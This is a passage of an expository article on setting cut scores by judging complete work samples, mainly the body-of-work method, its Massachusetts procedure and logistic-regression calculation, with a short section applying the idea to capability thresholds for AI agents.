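# Setting Cut Scores by Judging Whole Work Samples, in Education and for AI Agents

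## Cut scores and the case for judging complete work

A cut score is the point on a test's score scale that separates two adjacent performance levels, such as Basic and Proficient. School systems use cut scores to report how many students reach each level and to decide who may graduate, and licensing boards use them to decide who may practise a profession. The process of choosing a cut score is usually called standard setting. An agency assembles a panel of teachers and other informed people, trains them, collects their judgments about what adequate performance looks like, and converts those judgments into a cut score. On a multiple-choice test, the panelists can go through the questions one by one. On a test made up of essays, extended problems or portfolios, they can instead read what examinees wrote, decide which performance level each examinee's work belongs to, and set the cut score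 where their classifications change from one level to the next.

Agencies report levels largely because scores alone mean little to most readers. *Setting Performance Standards on Educational Assessments and Criteria for Evaluating the Process* (Hambleton, 1999) uses an example from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's tests of samples of students in grades 4, 8 and 12. Few people would know how to interpret a two-point change in the average mathematics score between 1992 and 1996. A rise from 30% to 35% in the share of students at the Proficient level is easier to understand, if Proficient is clearly defined.

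### Standards, level descriptions and panels

Deciding what is good enough and finding where that level begins on the score scale are separate tasks. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, adopt the measurement theorist Michael Kane's terms for the results. The performance standard is the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, and the passing score is a point on the scale. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, treats the standard as policy and the cut score as that policy put into operation. For instance, the national assessment's general definition of Proficient is solid academic performance and competence over challenging subject matter. That definition does not determine a score, but Proficient begins at 302 on the grade 12 reading scale, according to the minutes of the National Assessment Governing Board's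 *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2011).

The field uses these terms loosely. Hambleton knowingly uses "performance standard" for both the standard and the cut score, explaining that few of his colleagues separated them. Rogers and Ricker (2006), in *Establishing Performance Standards and Setting Cut-Scores*, separate them because this helps show what evidence each one needs. The distinction seems worth keeping because a panel can set the wrong cut score for a sensible standard, and setting a cut score carefully won't fix a poor standard.

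Level descriptions state what students at each level know and can do in a particular subject and grade. In the national assessment's descriptions for grade 4 reading, reprinted in Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a Basic reader makes fairly obvious connections and simple inferences, a Proficient reader draws conclusions from the text, and an Advanced reader can judge the text critically. Writing these descriptions is a lot of work, since three levels in two subjects across six grades require 36 of them. They are also hard to write well. Cizek and colleagues point out that a vague description gives panelists no guidance, but a detailed list of skills will be false of many students at the level, because students are placed in levels by their total score and two students can reach the same total with different strengths.

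The panel then works from the descriptions. Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 people for each group, and Hambleton gives 15 to 20 as typical for a state test. Panelists usually judge in rounds. They first judge alone, then see how their judgments compare with everyone else's, discuss the differences, and judge again. Panels for the national assessment have gone through as many as five rounds. Hambleton reports that discussion mostly brings panelists closer together and often leaves the average cut score about where it was. Some researchers have concluded that panelists would do better to spend the time judging more examinee responses. Others defend discussion because it sometimes moves the cut score and because panelists trust the result more afterwards.

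The panel only recommends a cut score. A state board or licensing agency makes the final decision and may adjust the score for policy reasons.

In 1978 Gene Glass argued that cut scores are either plainly arbitrary or rest on arbitrary premises. The usual reply, which Rogers and Ricker summarize, is that cut scores are arbitrary in the sense of depending on judgment but need not be capricious. Cizek's *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* describes how specialists came to abandon the assumption, common among early writers, that a correct cut score existed and that the panel's task was to estimate it. Without a true value to compare against, defenders of a cut score have to rely on the soundness of the procedure, the agreement among panelists, and the likelihood that a second panel would set a similar score.

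### The Angoff method and long answers

The most common way to collect the judgments is named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971, though the version in general use comes from a footnote. Each panelist imagines 100 examinees who would only just deserve the higher level and estimates how many would answer each question correctly. If a panelist's estimates for three questions are 90, 60 and 40, the panelist expects a barely qualified examinee to earn 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.9 points out of 3. The panelist's cut score is the sum over all the questions, and the panel's cut score is the average of the panelists' cut scores.

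This is an odd task for a teacher, even on multiple-choice questions. Radwan and Rogers observe in *A Critical Analysis of the Body of Work Method for Setting Cut-Scores* that nobody estimates success rates for hypothetical students in their daily work, and that doing so consistently becomes harder when a test needs several cut scores. Essays are harder still because they are scored on a scale, perhaps from 1 to 6, rather than marked right or wrong. The extended form of this estimation method therefore has panelists estimate the average score that barely qualified examinees would earn. To do this properly, a panelist has to picture a range of imaginary essays and guess how the scorers would mark them.

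Having few tasks also makes each error in judgment matter more. On a test of 40 one-point questions, a panelist who misjudges one question by 0.2 points shifts their cut score by 0.5% of the scale, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. On a test of two essays worth 6 points each, misjudging one essay by a point shifts the cut score by more than 8%, and only one other estimate might offset the error.

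The Angoff method can still be used for essays. Zieky and Perie call the extension straightforward, and Ricker cites a trial of a weighted version in which panelists were confident in their ratings. But a test with long answers also produces plenty of real work, so it seems strange to ask panelists to imagine a borderline essay. Abbott (2006) points out in *Setting Cut-Scores for Complex Performance Assessments* that teachers already compare student work with descriptions of quality, and that seeing real work can keep a panel from setting a cut score unrealistically high or low. Zieky and Perie also prefer judgments of actual performance wherever an agency can get them. These are reasons to expect that panelists will judge real work better than imagined work, but evidence is needed to tell whether the resulting cut scores are steadier.

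Judging complete work has its own drawbacks. The panel cannot meet until examinees have taken the test and scorers have marked it, whereas an Angoff panel can meet beforehand. Staff have to select and copy many legible papers. Hambleton also warns that when most of a test is multiple-choice, panelists may simply count the correct answers instead of judging the quality of the work.

### Four kinds of judgment

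In 2000, Hambleton, Jaeger, Plake and Mills proposed classifying standard-setting methods by what the panelist must judge. Hambleton restates the scheme, and D'Brot calls it popular in *A System of Performance Standards*.

| What panelists judge | What a panelist does | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and scoring guides | Predicts how a barely qualified examinee would do | Angoff, bookmark |
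| Examinees' work | Reads real responses and matches them to performance levels | Body of work, booklet classification, paper selection, analytic judgment |
| Score profiles | Looks at a set of scores on different parts of a test and decides what overall result they deserve | Dominant profile, policy capturing |
| Examinees themselves | Classifies people whose abilities the panelist knows | Contrasting groups, borderline group |

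In the bookmark method, panelists go through the questions from easiest to hardest and mark where a barely qualified examinee would probably start to fail. In the contrasting-groups method, teachers might sort their own students into qualified and unqualified groups, and the cut score is usually the score at which the two groups are equally common.

The body-of-work method, paper selection and analytic judgment belong in the second row. In the body-of-work method, panelists assign each complete work sample (everything one examinee produced on the test) to a performance level, and a statistical model finds the score that best separates adjacent levels. In paper selection, panelists pick boundary papers, which are pieces of work at the edge between two levels, and the cut score comes from the scores on those papers. In analytic judgment, panelists classify the answers to each question separately,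 and the cut scores for the questions add up to the cut score for the test.

Other writers classify the methods differently. Zieky and Perie treat the body-of-work method as a type of contrasting-groups method, since both are used to find the score that best divides two sets of classifications. Rogers and Ricker group body of work and analytic judgment with the bookmark method, because all three attach questions or tests to locations on the score scale. Both groupings are based on how judgments are turned into a cut score, whereas the 2000 scheme sorts methods by the material panelists examine. The 2000 scheme is more useful for asking whether people can make the judgment at all.

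Plake and Hambleton, whom Abbott follows here, divide the methods in the second row into "holistic full-test" and "analytic component" methods. In a holistic method, judges give a complete work sample one overall classification, while in a component method they classify each part separately and a rule then combines the results.

Suppose a student writes an excellent persuasive essay that earns 5 points out of 6 and a thin story that earns 2. A panelist making component judgments might call the essay Advanced and the story Basic, and would not need to judge the two together because the rule combines them. A panelist making a holistic judgment reads both pieces and must choose one level, perhaps Proficient, deciding for themselves how to weigh the good essay against the weak story.

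The choice of scoring rule can decide whether a student passes. Zieky and Perie describe a test with a cut score of 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra. A student who scores 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra fails under conjunctive scoring, which requires passing each part separately. The same student passes under compensatory scoring, which lets a surplus in one part make up for a shortage in the other, because 20 + 36 equals 26 + 30. Holistic judgment only partly avoids this choice. A panelist may privately believe that nobody who writes such a thin story can be Proficient, however good the essay is. But the cut score applies to the total, so every student with 7 points is placed at the same level, whether the points came as 5 and 2 or as 4 and 3.

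### From Maine to the national assessment

Around 1990, critics of American schooling argued that multiple-choice tests narrowed the curriculum and rewarded lower-level skills, and reformers pressed for essays and practical tasks instead. These tests needed new ways to set cut scores, but standard setting changed more slowly. The National Academy of Education's *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement* (1993) describes the Angoff method as a first step towards achievement levels on the national assessment. Maine used the first version of the body-of-work method in 1993, and Massachusetts and New Hampshire later used a developed form of it. In Massachusetts, 209 panelists, about half of them classroom teachers, set cut scores in 12 subject areas. Analytic judgment had a smaller trial, with 14 panelists, on Pennsylvania's grade 8 mathematics test. The national assessment adopted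 body of work for its 2011 writing test in grades 8 and 12. *Developing Achievement Levels on the National Assessment of Educational Progress in Writing* (Bay, Clough and colleagues, 2012) documents that exercise at length. The stated reason for choosing the method was that the test yielded only two measures of performance for each student. The reason is a good one, although it came to the Governing Board's committee from Measured Progress, the company that had developed the method and was to carry out the exercise.

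### The same problem with AI agents

Long tasks for AI systems raise a similar difficulty. An agentic task is one that an AI system carries out over many steps with tools, such as finding and repairing a fault in a large program or taking an analysis from raw data to a written report. It leaves a product and a transcript, which records what the agent did. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or regulator has said will trigger safeguards or other action. A capability determination is the decision about whether a model has reached that threshold.

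Suppose a threshold refers to a model that can do the work of an experienced engineer without help, and a model finishes 11 of 20 long tasks and partly completes 5 more. The threshold is a performance standard and the task count is a score, so somebody has to decide whether 11 is enough to meet the standard. The tasks are few and long, and partial success matters, which are the same conditions that make the Angoff method hard to use on essays. An Angoff panel would arguably have more difficulty here than in a school, because teachers have met many students who were only just proficient. Engineers may never have seen a model that only just has the ability in question, though they can read what this model produced.

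As in education, the two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Zieky and Perie give the example of licensing airline pilots, where passing a candidate who deserves to fail does more harm than failing one who deserves to pass. This is a reason to set the cut score higher. For a dangerous capability, the same reasoning would favor a lower cut score, because the more harmful mistake is likely to be concluding that a model is below the threshold when it has already crossed it.

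## How a body-of-work panel proceeds

Kingston, Kahl, Sweeney and Bay described the body-of-work method in a 2001 book chapter, using the Massachusetts state tests as their example. Radwan and Rogers restate the procedure in detail and describe a shorter version that later replaced it. Their running example is the grade 8 mathematics panel, whose 16 panelists had to set three cut scores because Massachusetts reported four levels: Advanced, Proficient, Needs Improvement and one below that. The test had six extended problems scored on a 4-point scale, five short-answer questions and 21 multiple-choice questions, so a perfect paper was presumably worth 6 × 4 + 5 + 21 = 50 points.

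### Descriptions and folders

Policymakers first name the levels and write a general description of each, with advice from a committee of people involved in the schools. In the general descriptions for Massachusetts, Advanced students give sophisticated solutions to complex problems, Proficient students solve a wide variety of problems, and students at Needs Improvement solve some simple ones. Subject specialists then add specific statements about what students at each level can do, and in these they have to define what counts as sophisticated.

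Cizek and colleagues recommend that a separate committee write the descriptions before the panel meets, but agencies don't always manage this. *A Report of a Standard Setting Method for Alternate Assessments* (Olson, Mead and Payne, 2002) describes panels that revised the draft descriptions as they classified the portfolios of students with significant disabilities. Such revision can fix a bad description while there is still time, but it also lets panelists settle a disagreement about a piece of work by changing the description they were supposed to match it to.

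Staff then assemble folders of work that scorers have already marked. A pinpointing folder holds 20 work samples, five at each of four neighboring scores such as 43, 44, 45 and 46. Together these folders cover the scores from the highest down to roughly what a student could get by guessing. Kingston and colleagues put that chance score at a quarter of the number of multiple-choice questions plus one point for each written-answer question. For the mathematics test, that is about 11 points if only the extended problems count as written-answer questions. The 40 scores from 11 to 50 then fill ten folders, as in the published example.

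The rangefinding folder holds 30 work samples, three from each pinpointing folder. Staff take the best of the five samples at each pinpointing folder's highest score and the two weakest of the five at its lowest score. If panelists put all three in the same level, the samples in between very likely belong there too. Choosing samples this way also exaggerates the usual difference between nearby scores, since the best sample at 46 and the weakest at 43 probably differ by more than typical samples at those scores.

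The training folder has only five samples, the top one from every second pinpointing folder. All five appear again in the rangefinding folder.

### Training and rangefinding

Panelists begin by taking the test and marking their own answers, which shows them how hard the test is. Facilitators advise them to keep their scores to themselves so that the exercise feels less threatening. Panelists in Massachusetts tended not to take the test before they arrived, so Radwan and Rogers agree with Kingston and colleagues that panelists should take it on site.

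The panel then goes through the questions, scoring guides and level descriptions, and practices on the training folder. Each panelist ranks the five samples by quality and compares that ranking with the order of the samples' scores. If the two differ, the group discusses why. The panelist may be giving weight to something the scorers ignored, such as neat presentation. Next, panelists assign each sample to a level, see everyone's choices on a screen and try to reach consensus.

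For rangefinding, panelists receive a form that lists the 30 samples from highest to lowest quality. They copy in the levels they gave the five training samples, changing any they wish, and classify the other 25 on their own. Judging a sample as a whole takes some discipline, so after a trial for the national writing assessment, Bay and colleagues had panelists make notes on both of a student's essays before selecting a level for the pair.

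The panel then discusses the samples, starting from a count of how many panelists put each one in each level. There isn't time to cover every sample. Staff for the national assessment picked about eight that had divided the panel or that most panelists had placed in a different level from samples with similar scores. In the second round, a panelist who wants a higher cut score for Proficient moves some samples from Proficient down to the level below, rather than naming a new score.

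The five training samples are also in the rangefinding folder, so the panel has tried to agree on a sixth of its material before rangefinding starts. High agreement on those five is therefore weak evidence of how well readers would agree if they worked separately.

### The Massachusetts tallies

If more than two-thirds of the panelists put all three samples from a folder in the same level, the panel does not study that folder further. With 16 panelists, this takes 11 votes. The published tallies cover the three folders with the highest scores. In each folder, sample 1 is the best paper with the highest score, and samples 19 and 20 are the weakest papers with the lowest score.

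| Folder | Work sample | Advanced | Proficient | Needs Improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 19 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 19 | unknown | unknown | probably 2 | |
| 3 | 20 | unknown | unknown | probably 3 | |

The last two rows are partly reconstructed because the table in Radwan and Rogers appears to be misaligned. It has counts of 2 and 3 for Needs Improvement beside the last sample in folder 2 and the first in folder 3, which would bring the totals for those rows to 18 and 19. Radwan and Rogers's percentages for folder 2 add up to 100 without a third level, so the stray counts probably belong to the last two samples in folder 3. More than two-thirds of the panel called each of those samples Proficient.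 If the reconstruction is right, sample 19 had 11 to 14 votes for Proficient, and sample 20 had 11 to 13.

Folder 1 was clearly Advanced and folder 3 clearly Proficient. No sample in folder 2 got 11 votes for either level, so the panel then studied all 20 samples in it. But if two more panelists had called the last sample in folder 1 Proficient, the panel would have had to study that folder as well. The rule assumes that panelists disagree because the work is close to a boundary, but they might disagree because a description is vague or because a student did some problems well and others badly.

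For pinpointing, the panel splits into as many groups as there are cut scores, and the groups exchange folders until every panelist has judged each one. Panelists now choose only between the two adjacent levels, and can write a comment if neither seems right. With 16 panelists and five samples at each score, folder 2 produced 80 judgments per score. Panelists chose Advanced 72 times at a score of 46, 58 times at 45, 46 times at 44 and 29 times at 43. The published count of Proficient judgments at 43 is 34, which leaves 17 judgments unaccounted for. Even so, Advanced had clearly lost its majority at that score, so the cut score had to be in the low 40s. A logistic regression gave the exact figure.

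In rangefinding, 6 of the 16 panelists declined to call the best sample with a score of 46 Advanced. In pinpointing, panelists declined only 8 times in 80 judgments across all five samples with that score. Unless at least six of those eight judgments were of the best sample, some panelists had become more generous toward it. Perhaps a paper scoring 46 looks better beside a 43 than beside a perfect paper. If so, the level that panelists assign depends partly on the other samples in the folder.

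### Leaving out uneven work

To simplify the panelists' task, staff leave samples of uneven quality out of the folders, so the folders are not a random selection of student work. Under the Massachusetts criteria that Radwan and Rogers list, a student's highest and lowest scores on the extended questions can differ by no more than one point. On a writing question, the two scorers must have given the same score. The multiple-choice score must also be close to what the written answers predict, with a regression residual of no more than 0.50. If that residual is in raw points, it is half a question, which would be very strict.

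The limit on the extended questions is strict too. Suppose a student earns 18 of the 24 points on six problems scored from 0 to 4. The student could have earned those points in 426 ways, and only one, 3 points on every problem, passes the filter. Some of these patterns are more common than others among real students, so the filter will remove a smaller share of students than the count suggests. It would still remove a student with scores of 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 and 0.

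A panelist can place the student with six 3s fairly easily because all the answers are of similar quality. The other student's work is hard to place for the same reason as an excellent essay paired with a thin story, and panelists will probably disagree about it. Filtering therefore makes the task easier and should raise agreement. It also makes the two-thirds rule more dependable by removing one cause of disagreement unrelated to how close the work is to a boundary.

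A total score is least informative about the quality of uneven work, but the cut score also applies to students who produce it. When uneven work is filtered out, agreement among panelists probably overstates how well they would agree about students in general. The effect on the cut score is less clear. If panelists would on average treat uneven and even work with the same total alike, the cut score should stay about where it is, and only the uncertainty would be understated. But if many panelists would refuse to call a student Proficient after one worthless answer, they would want a higher total from students with uneven work, and the filtered cut score would be too low for that group. A panel can't find out which is true without seeing uneven work.

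Technical advisers to the national writing assessment recommended keeping samples in which a student's two essay scores were more than a point apart. Olson and colleagues instead looked for portfolios of consistent quality, and found that a few schools supplied a large share of them, so they had to limit the number from any one school. Filtering for consistency can therefore also favor certain schools, and perhaps certain ways of teaching. Keeping some uneven samples in the folder and reporting agreement on them separately would take panelists some time, but it would show how far an agency can trust the cut score for such students.

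Leaving out work that seems too obvious to judge can also cause problems. In the trial for the national assessment, staff excluded samples with top marks on both essays because they expected everyone to call them Advanced. Some panelists then found nothing in the set good enough for Advanced, so staff couldn't calculate an Advanced cut score for those panelists. The technical advisers supported putting the top-scoring work back.

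### Scores, order and the choice of panelists

In the original procedure, panelists see the score for each written answer and a plus or minus beside each multiple-choice question. They need the plus and minus marks because they cannot judge a multiple-choice answer without knowing whether it is right. Hiding the scores for written answers, however, keeps the panelists' opinions more independent of the scorers'.

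Hiding scores from panelists does little good if the order of the samples reveals them. Olson and colleagues concealed the scores and did not tell panelists that the portfolios were in score order, but the panelists worked it out. By the end of three days, they were mostly looking for the point where one level changed to the next, much as in the bookmark method, instead of classifying each portfolio separately. Between 71% and 97% of their ratings matched the level implied by the portfolio's total score, depending on grade and subject, but Olson and colleagues warn that some of this consistency may be superficial. They advise random order unless the agency openly adopts the bookmark method and explains the ordering to everyone.

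Agencies put samples in order mainly to save time. In the trial for the national writing assessment, panelists took up to three hours to classify 50 samples even with them in order. Measured Progress, the company that ran the trial, usually gives panels 30 to 50 samples. It considers that enough to set a stable cut score without exhausting the panelists.

Some panelists in the trial complained that reading weak work first had lowered their expectations. One had avoided this by reading a sample from each end of the range and then one from the middle. After a long discussion, the group generally favored keeping the score order. A later pilot also ordered the samples from low to high, and staff had the impression that most panelists read them in that order. Staff considered reversing the order for half the panel, which would have helped to show whether order affected the cut scores. Partly for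 logistical reasons, they reversed it for everyone instead.

Even without such a bias, presenting samples in score order weakens the evidence. Panelists who know that one sample outscored another will seldom put the higher-scoring one in a lower level, so their classifications will rise with the scores whether or not they would have noticed a difference in quality themselves. Random order seems easier to manage in pinpointing, where panelists compare fewer samples and choose between only two levels. The national pilot presented its pinpointing samples without regard to score.

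Choosing panelists means balancing expertise against representation. Across all subjects in Massachusetts, about half the panelists were teachers, 21.5% were administrators, 16.7% were business representatives, 7.2% came from higher education, and 3.8% were members of school committees or local and state government. Kingston and colleagues gave no breakdown for the mathematics panel. The target for the national assessment was 55% teachers, 15% other educators and 30% members of the public, and the members of the public chosen for the trial had jobs that equipped them to judge writing.

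Cizek and colleagues point out that experts may not be typical of a profession. They consider this more acceptable when the aim is to raise expectations than when the cut score decides who gets a diploma. Scoring experience can also make it harder for panelists to judge work as a whole. Many of the panelists in Olson's exercise had helped to score the portfolios, and they were tempted to go back to awarding points when they were unsure of a level.

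### The version without pinpointing

Preparing and printing the pinpointing folders takes a lot of staff time, and judging them takes the panel an extra day. The later version drops pinpointing because rangefinding alone had produced nearly the same cut scores. To make up for the lost detail, staff put two or three samples at every score into the rangefinding folder. Panelists classify these samples, discuss them and classify them again.

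This saves more work for staff than for panelists. On the Massachusetts mathematics scale, two or three samples at each of 40 scores would make a folder of 80 to 120. Under the original procedure, a panel that studied one pinpointing folder for each cut score would have read 81 different samples, 30 from rangefinding and 51 new. Radwan and Rogers still consider the newer folder large. They suggest testing whether a panel could begin with every other score and then add the skipped scores near the cut scores, which would bring back a small version of pinpointing.

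Some agencies have too little work to choose from. Olson and colleagues had about 250 portfolios per grade, with few at many of the scores, and they lacked the time and material for pinpointing. Sometimes the panel could see that the level changed between two adjacent portfolios, but the portfolios' scores were too far apart to locate the cut score well. Panelists also sometimes felt that the cut score depended on where they put a single portfolio. Wyse, Bunch and colleagues (2014) describe gaps between scores, inconsistent raters and a lack of transparency as common problems with the method. In *A Body of Work Standard-Setting Method With Construct Maps*, they address these problems with construct maps, which show how skill develops along a scale.

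### When examinees did different tasks

The grade 8 panelists in Massachusetts all judged answers to the same questions, but the method does not strictly require this. Evans (2023), in *Applying a Contrasting Groups Standard Setting Methodology to a Large-Scale Performance Assessment*, traces the method's origins to work with portfolios and other collections of complex tasks in Kentucky and elsewhere. Panels can handle a modest variety of tasks. For the national writing assessment, each student wrote on two of 22 tasks, and staff used a common scale to order the samples by score. Each group of panelists judged seven or eight samples from each of seven pairs of tasks.

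The portfolios that Olson and colleagues describe varied much more. They could contain videotapes, photographs, interviews and checklists, and the entries differed for each student. Scorers used the same guide for every portfolio. They rated each entry for the student's performance, the appropriateness of the work and the level of assistance, and they gave one rating per subject for the settings in which the student had worked. Comparisons between students therefore depended on the scoring guide and the level descriptions rather than on shared questions.

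Whole portfolios were also too long for the panel to read in the time it had. Staff reduced each one to a single entry per content area, chosen to represent the student's overall performance, so that panelists could judge 15 portfolios for each grade and subject. The level descriptions took account of how many settings a student could function in, and panelists doubted that a reduced portfolio could show this. Staff told them that the selection had preserved such evidence wherever possible, which only partly reassured them. Their concern was reasonable, because they were judging extracts, while the cut score would apply to scores on complete portfolios.

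From 2014–15 to 2018–19, some New Hampshire districts relied mainly on their own classroom assessments instead of state tests in most grades. At its largest, the program covered about 10,000 students in 13 districts. All the districts shared only one performance task in each grade and subject. The state collected neither scores on individual questions nor portfolios, so it could not assemble folders of work samples and used the contrasting-groups method instead.

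At the end of the year, teachers used everything they knew from the year's work to match each of their own students to a level description. A regression turned these classifications into cut scores for students' end-of-year averages. Because a 3 in one district might not mean the same as a 3 in another, each combination of district, subject and grade needed its own cut scores, and the state had to set them again every year.

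The New Hampshire teachers had seen far more of each student's work than a panel could read. But the 16 panelists in Massachusetts all read the same papers, so anyone could count how often they disagreed. In New Hampshire, the teacher who classified a student had often also given the marks behind the student's average. A teacher's general opinion of a student could influence both, making the classifications agree with the scores for reasons other than the quality of the student's work. The state had some outside checks, including the common tasks for comparing scoring across districts and a standardized test once in each span of grades.

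## From classifications to a cut score

When a body-of-work panel finishes its last round, staff have a score for every work sample and a performance level from every panelist who read it. The levels rarely change at a single score. In an illustration by Cizek and colleagues, 20 panelists classify work from a 50-point language arts test, and the scores of work called Basic overlap even with those of work called Advanced. Staff need a rule that turns these overlapping judgments into one number for each boundary. The body-of-work method uses logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, to estimate how the probability that a panelist puts work at or above a given level changes with the work's score.

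### The equation

Four levels have three boundaries, so staff turn each classification into three yes-or-no codes. A sample classified as Proficient is coded 1 for "Basic or above", 1 for "Proficient or above" and 0 for "Advanced". Staff then run a separate regression for each boundary. *Developing Achievement Levels on the 2011 National Assessment of Educational Progress* (Bay, Dunn and colleagues, 2012) explains that a single regression on all four ordered levels would require assumptions about how the levels are related. Usually the assumption is that an extra point of score has the same effect at every boundary.

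For one boundary, let p be the probability that a panelist places a work sample with a given score at or above the level. A straight line cannot describe p, because it would eventually go below 0 or above 1. The odds, p/(1 − p), can take any positive value, and their natural logarithm can take any value at all, so a straight line can describe the logarithm:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × score

Here a is the intercept and b is the slope. (Radwan and Rogers, as well as Bay and colleagues, swap the two names in their text, but the algebra is correct only with the names used here.) Each additional score point multiplies the odds by e^b. The plot of p against the score is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1.

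The method puts the cut score where p = 0.5. The odds there are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so 0 = a + b × cut score, and therefore

cut score = −a/b

The score can be a count of points or another measure, such as the estimate of each student's ability that Bay and colleagues used for the national writing assessment.

### A worked example

In this invented example, ten panelists each read the same five work samples, which score 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34 points, and decide whether each is at least Proficient.

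| Score | "Proficient or above", out of 10 | Fitted probability | Fitted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1 | 0.089 | 0.89 |
| 28 | 2 | 0.227 | 2.27 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.469 | 4.69 |
| 32 | 7 | 0.727 | 7.27 |
| 34 | 9 | 0.889 | 8.89 |

The regression finds the a and b that make the panel's actual classifications as probable as possible. They are the values that meet two conditions. First, the fitted counts must add up to the number of yes judgments, which is 24. Second, the fitted counts multiplied by their scores must add up to the same total as the actual counts multiplied by theirs, which is 26 × 1 + 28 × 2 + 30 × 5 + 32 × 7 + 34 × 9 = 762. No formula gives a and b directly, so a computer adjusts them repeatedly until both conditions hold. The result is a = −16.654 and b = 0.551. The cut score is 16.654/0.551, or about 30.2, and each extra point multiplies the odds of a yes by about 1.7.

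Students earn whole points, so a student with 30 falls just short and a student with 31 is Proficient. Similarly, in the Massachusetts mathematics exercise, the regression put the Advanced cut score at 42.7, and students needed 43. Agencies don't always round up, however. Radwan and Rogers give an example where the computed cut score for a lower boundary is 20.5, and they advise rounding it down to 20. A student with 20 points then gets the higher level, although the curve gives that work a probability below one half. Cizek and colleagues describe the cut score as the point where the likelihood reaches or first exceeds 50%, which would make it 21.

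Cizek and colleagues mention a simpler calculation, which is to average the scores of the work in each level and take the midpoint between adjacent averages. In the invented data, the samples' scores average 31.75 over the yes judgments and 28.38 over the no judgments, so the midpoint is 30.1, very close to the regression's cut score. But suppose staff had also included samples scoring 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50, and every panelist had called them Proficient or above. The average for the yes judgments would rise to 41.4 and the midpoint to 34.9, even though no panelist had changed their mind about where Proficient begins. The regression's cut score would move by about a hundredth of a point, because the curve already predicts that nearly every panelist will say yes at those scores.

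Cizek and colleagues also read cut scores off a graph, at the scores where the distributions for adjacent levels cross. They say this matches the regression, but the match is exact only when no one uses a third level at that score. If 8 panelists call a sample Below Basic, 8 call it Basic and 2 call it Proficient, the two lower levels are tied, yet 10 of the 18 judgments, or 56%, are "Basic or above".

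### Why one half

Bay and colleagues justify 0.5 by comparing it with chance. They argue that a panelist who classified work without looking at it would put it at or above the level half the time, so a probability above 0.5 implies that the panelist meant to put it there. The cut score marks the point where this intention begins.

This argument fits pinpointing, where panelists choose between two levels, but not rangefinding. A panelist who picked among four levels at random would place a sample at Basic or above 75% of the time, at Proficient or above 50%, and at Advanced 25%. Applied literally, the argument would require a different probability at each boundary.

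A better reason is that 0.5 produces the fewest disagreements with the panel. At any score where most judgments are "Proficient or above", calling the student Proficient agrees with more of those judgments than calling the student Basic would. This works like a majority vote at each score, smoothed by the curve. It also assumes that placing a student too high is exactly as bad as placing a student too low, and an agency that disagrees can choose another probability. The cut score for any p is

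cut score = −a/b + ln(p/(1 − p))/b

In the invented example, requiring a two-thirds probability raises the cut score from 30.2 to 31.5, and requiring 80% raises it to 32.7. Accepting one third lowers it to 29.0. Doubling the slope would halve each shift. The choice of probability therefore matters most when panelists' judgments change only gradually with the score, which is also when the data give the least precise estimate of the boundary.

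### When the regression fails

The calculation fails when a panelist's judgments are perfectly consistent with the scores. Suppose a panelist classifies every sample scoring 29 or lower as below Proficient and every sample scoring 31 or higher as Proficient or above. With the cut score at 30 and a slope of 1, the curve gives the panelist's classifications of the two samples nearest the boundary a joint probability of 0.53. That probability rises to 0.91 with a slope of 3 and 0.9999 with a slope of 10. A steeper curve always fits better, so no best slope exists. The computed cut score will settle near 30, the midpoint of the gap, but the slope and its standard error will depend on when the software stops iterating.

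The midpoint is still a sensible cut score in this case because it fairly summarizes what the panelist did. The width of the gap matters more. If the two nearest samples scored 27 and 33, any cut score in that six-point range would fit the classifications equally well, and the midpoint would partly reflect which samples staff happened to choose. Wyse and colleagues list score gaps among the method's common problems, and this is one way they can distort a cut score. The problem is worse when a panelist calls nothing Advanced, as some did in the national trial, because all of their codes for that boundary are 0 and no curve can locate a cut score.

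Clean splits are more likely when panelists read the samples in score order. They are also more likely for one panelist than for a whole panel, since panelists usually disagree about where to put the boundary.

Using samples near the boundary helps, up to a point. A judgment contributes to locating the cut score in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the boundary, 0.09 where p is 0.9 and 0.01 where p is 0.99. But the formula divides by the slope, which is hard to estimate from samples with similar scores. Suppose another panelist reads ten samples at 29 points and ten at 31. If the panelist calls 4 of the lower group and 6 of the higher group Proficient, the cut score is 30. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the cut score is 32.8, which is higher than the score of any sample the panelist read. If they are 4 and 4, the slope is zero and there is no cut score.

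### One regression or one for each panelist

The worked example pooled the judgments of all ten panelists, so its table could describe two very different panels. In the first, the panelists have roughly the same standard but are unsure about work near the boundary. In the second, each panelist is perfectly consistent, but their boundaries differ. One boundary is below 26, one is between 26 and 28, three are between 28 and 30, two are between 30 and 32, two are between 32 and 34, and one is above 34. The second panel would produce exactly the counts in the table, so a pooled regression would give the same cut score and slope for both panels.

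The alternative is to run a regression for each panelist and combine the results. Every split in the second panel is clean, so all ten regressions would fail, but midpoints can be used instead. If the two outermost boundaries are set at 25 and 35, the ten cut scores are 25, 27, 29, 29, 29, 31, 31, 33, 33 and 35. Their mean is 30.2 and their median is 30.

Bay and colleagues used the median for the national writing assessment so that one panelist with extreme views could not move the panel's cut score very far. If the strictest panelist in the example had a boundary at 50 instead of 35, the mean would rise to 31.7 and the median would stay at 30. The pooled regression would not change either, but only because the samples stop at 34 and the panelist would still say no to the same five.

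Separate regressions show how far panelists differ, and they let staff tell each panelist their own cut score before the next round. But each regression relies on one person's judgments, perhaps 50 of them, and only a few of those concern work near any particular boundary.

### Two standard errors

The standard error of a cut score estimates how much the score would vary if the exercise were repeated. Radwan and Rogers report two versions of this error for the Massachusetts mathematics test, one about three times as large as the other.

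One version starts from the panelists' separate cut scores. If s is their standard deviation and n is the number of panelists, then

standard error = s/√n

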